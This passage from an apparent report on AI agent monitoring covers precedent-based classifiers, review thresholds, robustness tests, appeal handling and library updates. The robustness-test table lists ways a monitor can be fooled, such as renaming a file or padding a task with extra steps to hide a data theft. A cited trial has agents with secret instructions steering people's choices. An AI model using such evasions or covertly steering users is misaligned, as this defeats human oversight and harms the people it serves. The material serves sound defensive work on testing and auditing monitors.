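If r = 0.136 and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 1% to about 7%. Sending reviewers more alarms could also lower r, so they might catch less harm in total.

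*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When alarms exceed it, the company has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The company can measure r by planting known harmful cases among the real ones.

The share of cases sent to human review can depend heavily on how reliable reviewers are assumed to be. *READY or Not* (2026) chose thresholds on one set of cases, then froze them and checked them on another. When it assumed that human review succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Many of the policies it tested met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

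### Tests of the measure

Accuracy on labelled cases doesn't show why the monitor reached its verdicts, so the team can change one thing at a time and see whether the verdicts change.

| Test | What should happen | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| swap the two cases | the score changes only if the builder chose a directional measure | a language model's verdict depends on which case comes first in its prompt |
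| change only a feature that should matter | the verdict changes | a theft gets the same verdict as its harmless twin |
| change only the wording | the verdict stays the same | renaming a file clears a theft |
| remove or add precedents | few verdicts change, for reasons reviewers accept | removing one precedent changes many unrelated verdicts |
| vary the weights over the disputed range | clear cases keep their verdicts | an obvious theft passes at a weight that one team prefers |
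| lengthen a routine task | the verdict stays the same | extra steps hide a theft, or long harmless tasks nearly always set off an alarm |
| compare groups and languages | error rates are similar | the monitor stops one group's harmless work far more often |

With equal weights, the measure fails one of these tests on N. A monitor that copies the nearest verdict allows N, and it would also allow N if the agent had used an issued credential, because N would then match the harmless precedent, Q, exactly. The issued credential would only lower N's similarity score with P from 0.50 to 0.29. A company that thinks the credential should affect the verdict has to change the weights or the design.

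User permission should get the most test pairs. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request didn't clearly permit overwriting the change's history. A good pair would keep the action the same and change only whether the user had asked for it.

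When the team varies the weights, a changed verdict can be informative without meaning that the measure has failed. The verdict on N changes when the credential's weight passes 2. If sales argues for a weight of 1 and security for 3, the verdict depends on how their dispute is settled, so the monitor should pass N to a person.

Long tasks need their own test because small error rates add up. If each action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, a harmless task of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one.

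The team should compare misses and false alarms separately across groups and languages, and check that it has enough cases for each. With 20 harmful cases in each language, detection rates of 95% and 85% differ by only two cases.

### Reporting the verdicts that change

Suppose the team rewords 400 cases and 12 verdicts change. The flip rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%. This rate can be low even if many alarms disappear, because most of the 400 cases were probably ordinary actions far from the threshold. If 40 cases originally set off an alarm and ten of them no longer do, rewording removed a quarter of the original alarms.

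The report should therefore give the number of cases, the flip rate and its interval, and show separately how many verdicts changed from harmful to harmless and how many changed the other way. It should also describe the rewording, since "reworded" could mean a new file name or a complete rewrite. If a language model makes the judgement, the team should also run the unchanged cases twice. If 2% of verdicts change between those two runs, much of the 3% could be noise.

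### What moderation appeals show

Appeals can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. The best evidence comes from social media, where the European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge moderation decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed about 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies reversed 52% of the platform decisions they reviewed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content.

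AI companies hear appeals too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed (Anthropic, 2026).

None of these figures measures the error rate across all decisions, because people choose whether to appeal. Anthropic's appeals amounted to only 3.5% of its bans, and some banned users who didn't appeal may have had good grounds but given up. A company needs to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

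Appeals can also make a monitor too lenient, because employees will complain when it stops their agent, but customers may never know that their data leaked. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that the centre accepts disputes about harmful content that a platform left up, as well as content that it removed. A company should likewise let customers challenge actions that its monitor allowed, and tell them when their data has gone somewhere unexpected.

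### What an appeal needs

Suppose the security team's weights are in force, so the unissued credential has a weight of 3. N is now nearest to P, with a score of 0.625, and the monitor stops it. The employee who assigned the task should receive:

- the precedents that the monitor relied on, here P, and the nearest one on the other side, Q, at 0.50
- the features that N and P share: the copying, the sending and the unissued credential
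- the features on which they differ: N's assignment and intact log, and P's deleted log
- the weights, the threshold if there is one, and the name of a person who can overrule the monitor.

The company may have to withhold some details of past incidents to protect customers or avoid helping attackers, but the person who hears the appeal needs the full record. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe decided more than 10,000 disputes in a year but could review the case itself in fewer than 3,000. It often ruled for the user when platforms supplied no details, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Ruling against a company that supplies no details gives it a reason to keep good records. That rule would suit actions that someone can undo, but not the release of an export that nobody can recall.

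The reviewer must also be able to distinguish N from P, and should record it when they do. Chen and Zhang point out that comparing the precedents two reviewers accepted shows where the reviewers disagree. Even if the reviewer sets P aside, N could still be harmful for another reason.

Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the monitor's verdict. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

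A company should also decide in advance who must act on a successful appeal and how soon, so that the ruling takes effect. The Appeals Centre's decisions, for example, don't bind platforms, and RTÉ reports that Meta carried out only about half of the reversals it had responded to by August 2025.

### When an appeal changes the library

The reason an appeal succeeds should determine what changes.

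| What the appeal shows | What the company does |
|---|---|
| the record was wrong, because the company had issued the credential | corrects the record and judges N again, but leaves the precedents alone |
| N differs from P in a way that matters, because a manager had approved the access | stores N as a harmless precedent that depends on the approval |
| P's label was wrong | relabels P and reviews every verdict that relied on it |
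| several appeals succeed for the same reason | asks the people who set the features and weights to reconsider them |

It is safer to make approval a condition for N to clear an action than to store it as one more feature. Suppose the company adds N to the library as harmless, with "a manager approved the access" as a feature with a weight of 1. Later, another agent does everything N's agent did but without approval. The new action's overlap is 7/8 = 0.875 with N and still 0.625 with P, so the monitor allows it. The approval would need a weight above 4.2 to make P the nearer precedent.

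Before any such change takes effect, the team can run last month's actions through the new library. Reviewers should then check the verdicts that change, starting with those that go from harmful to harmless.
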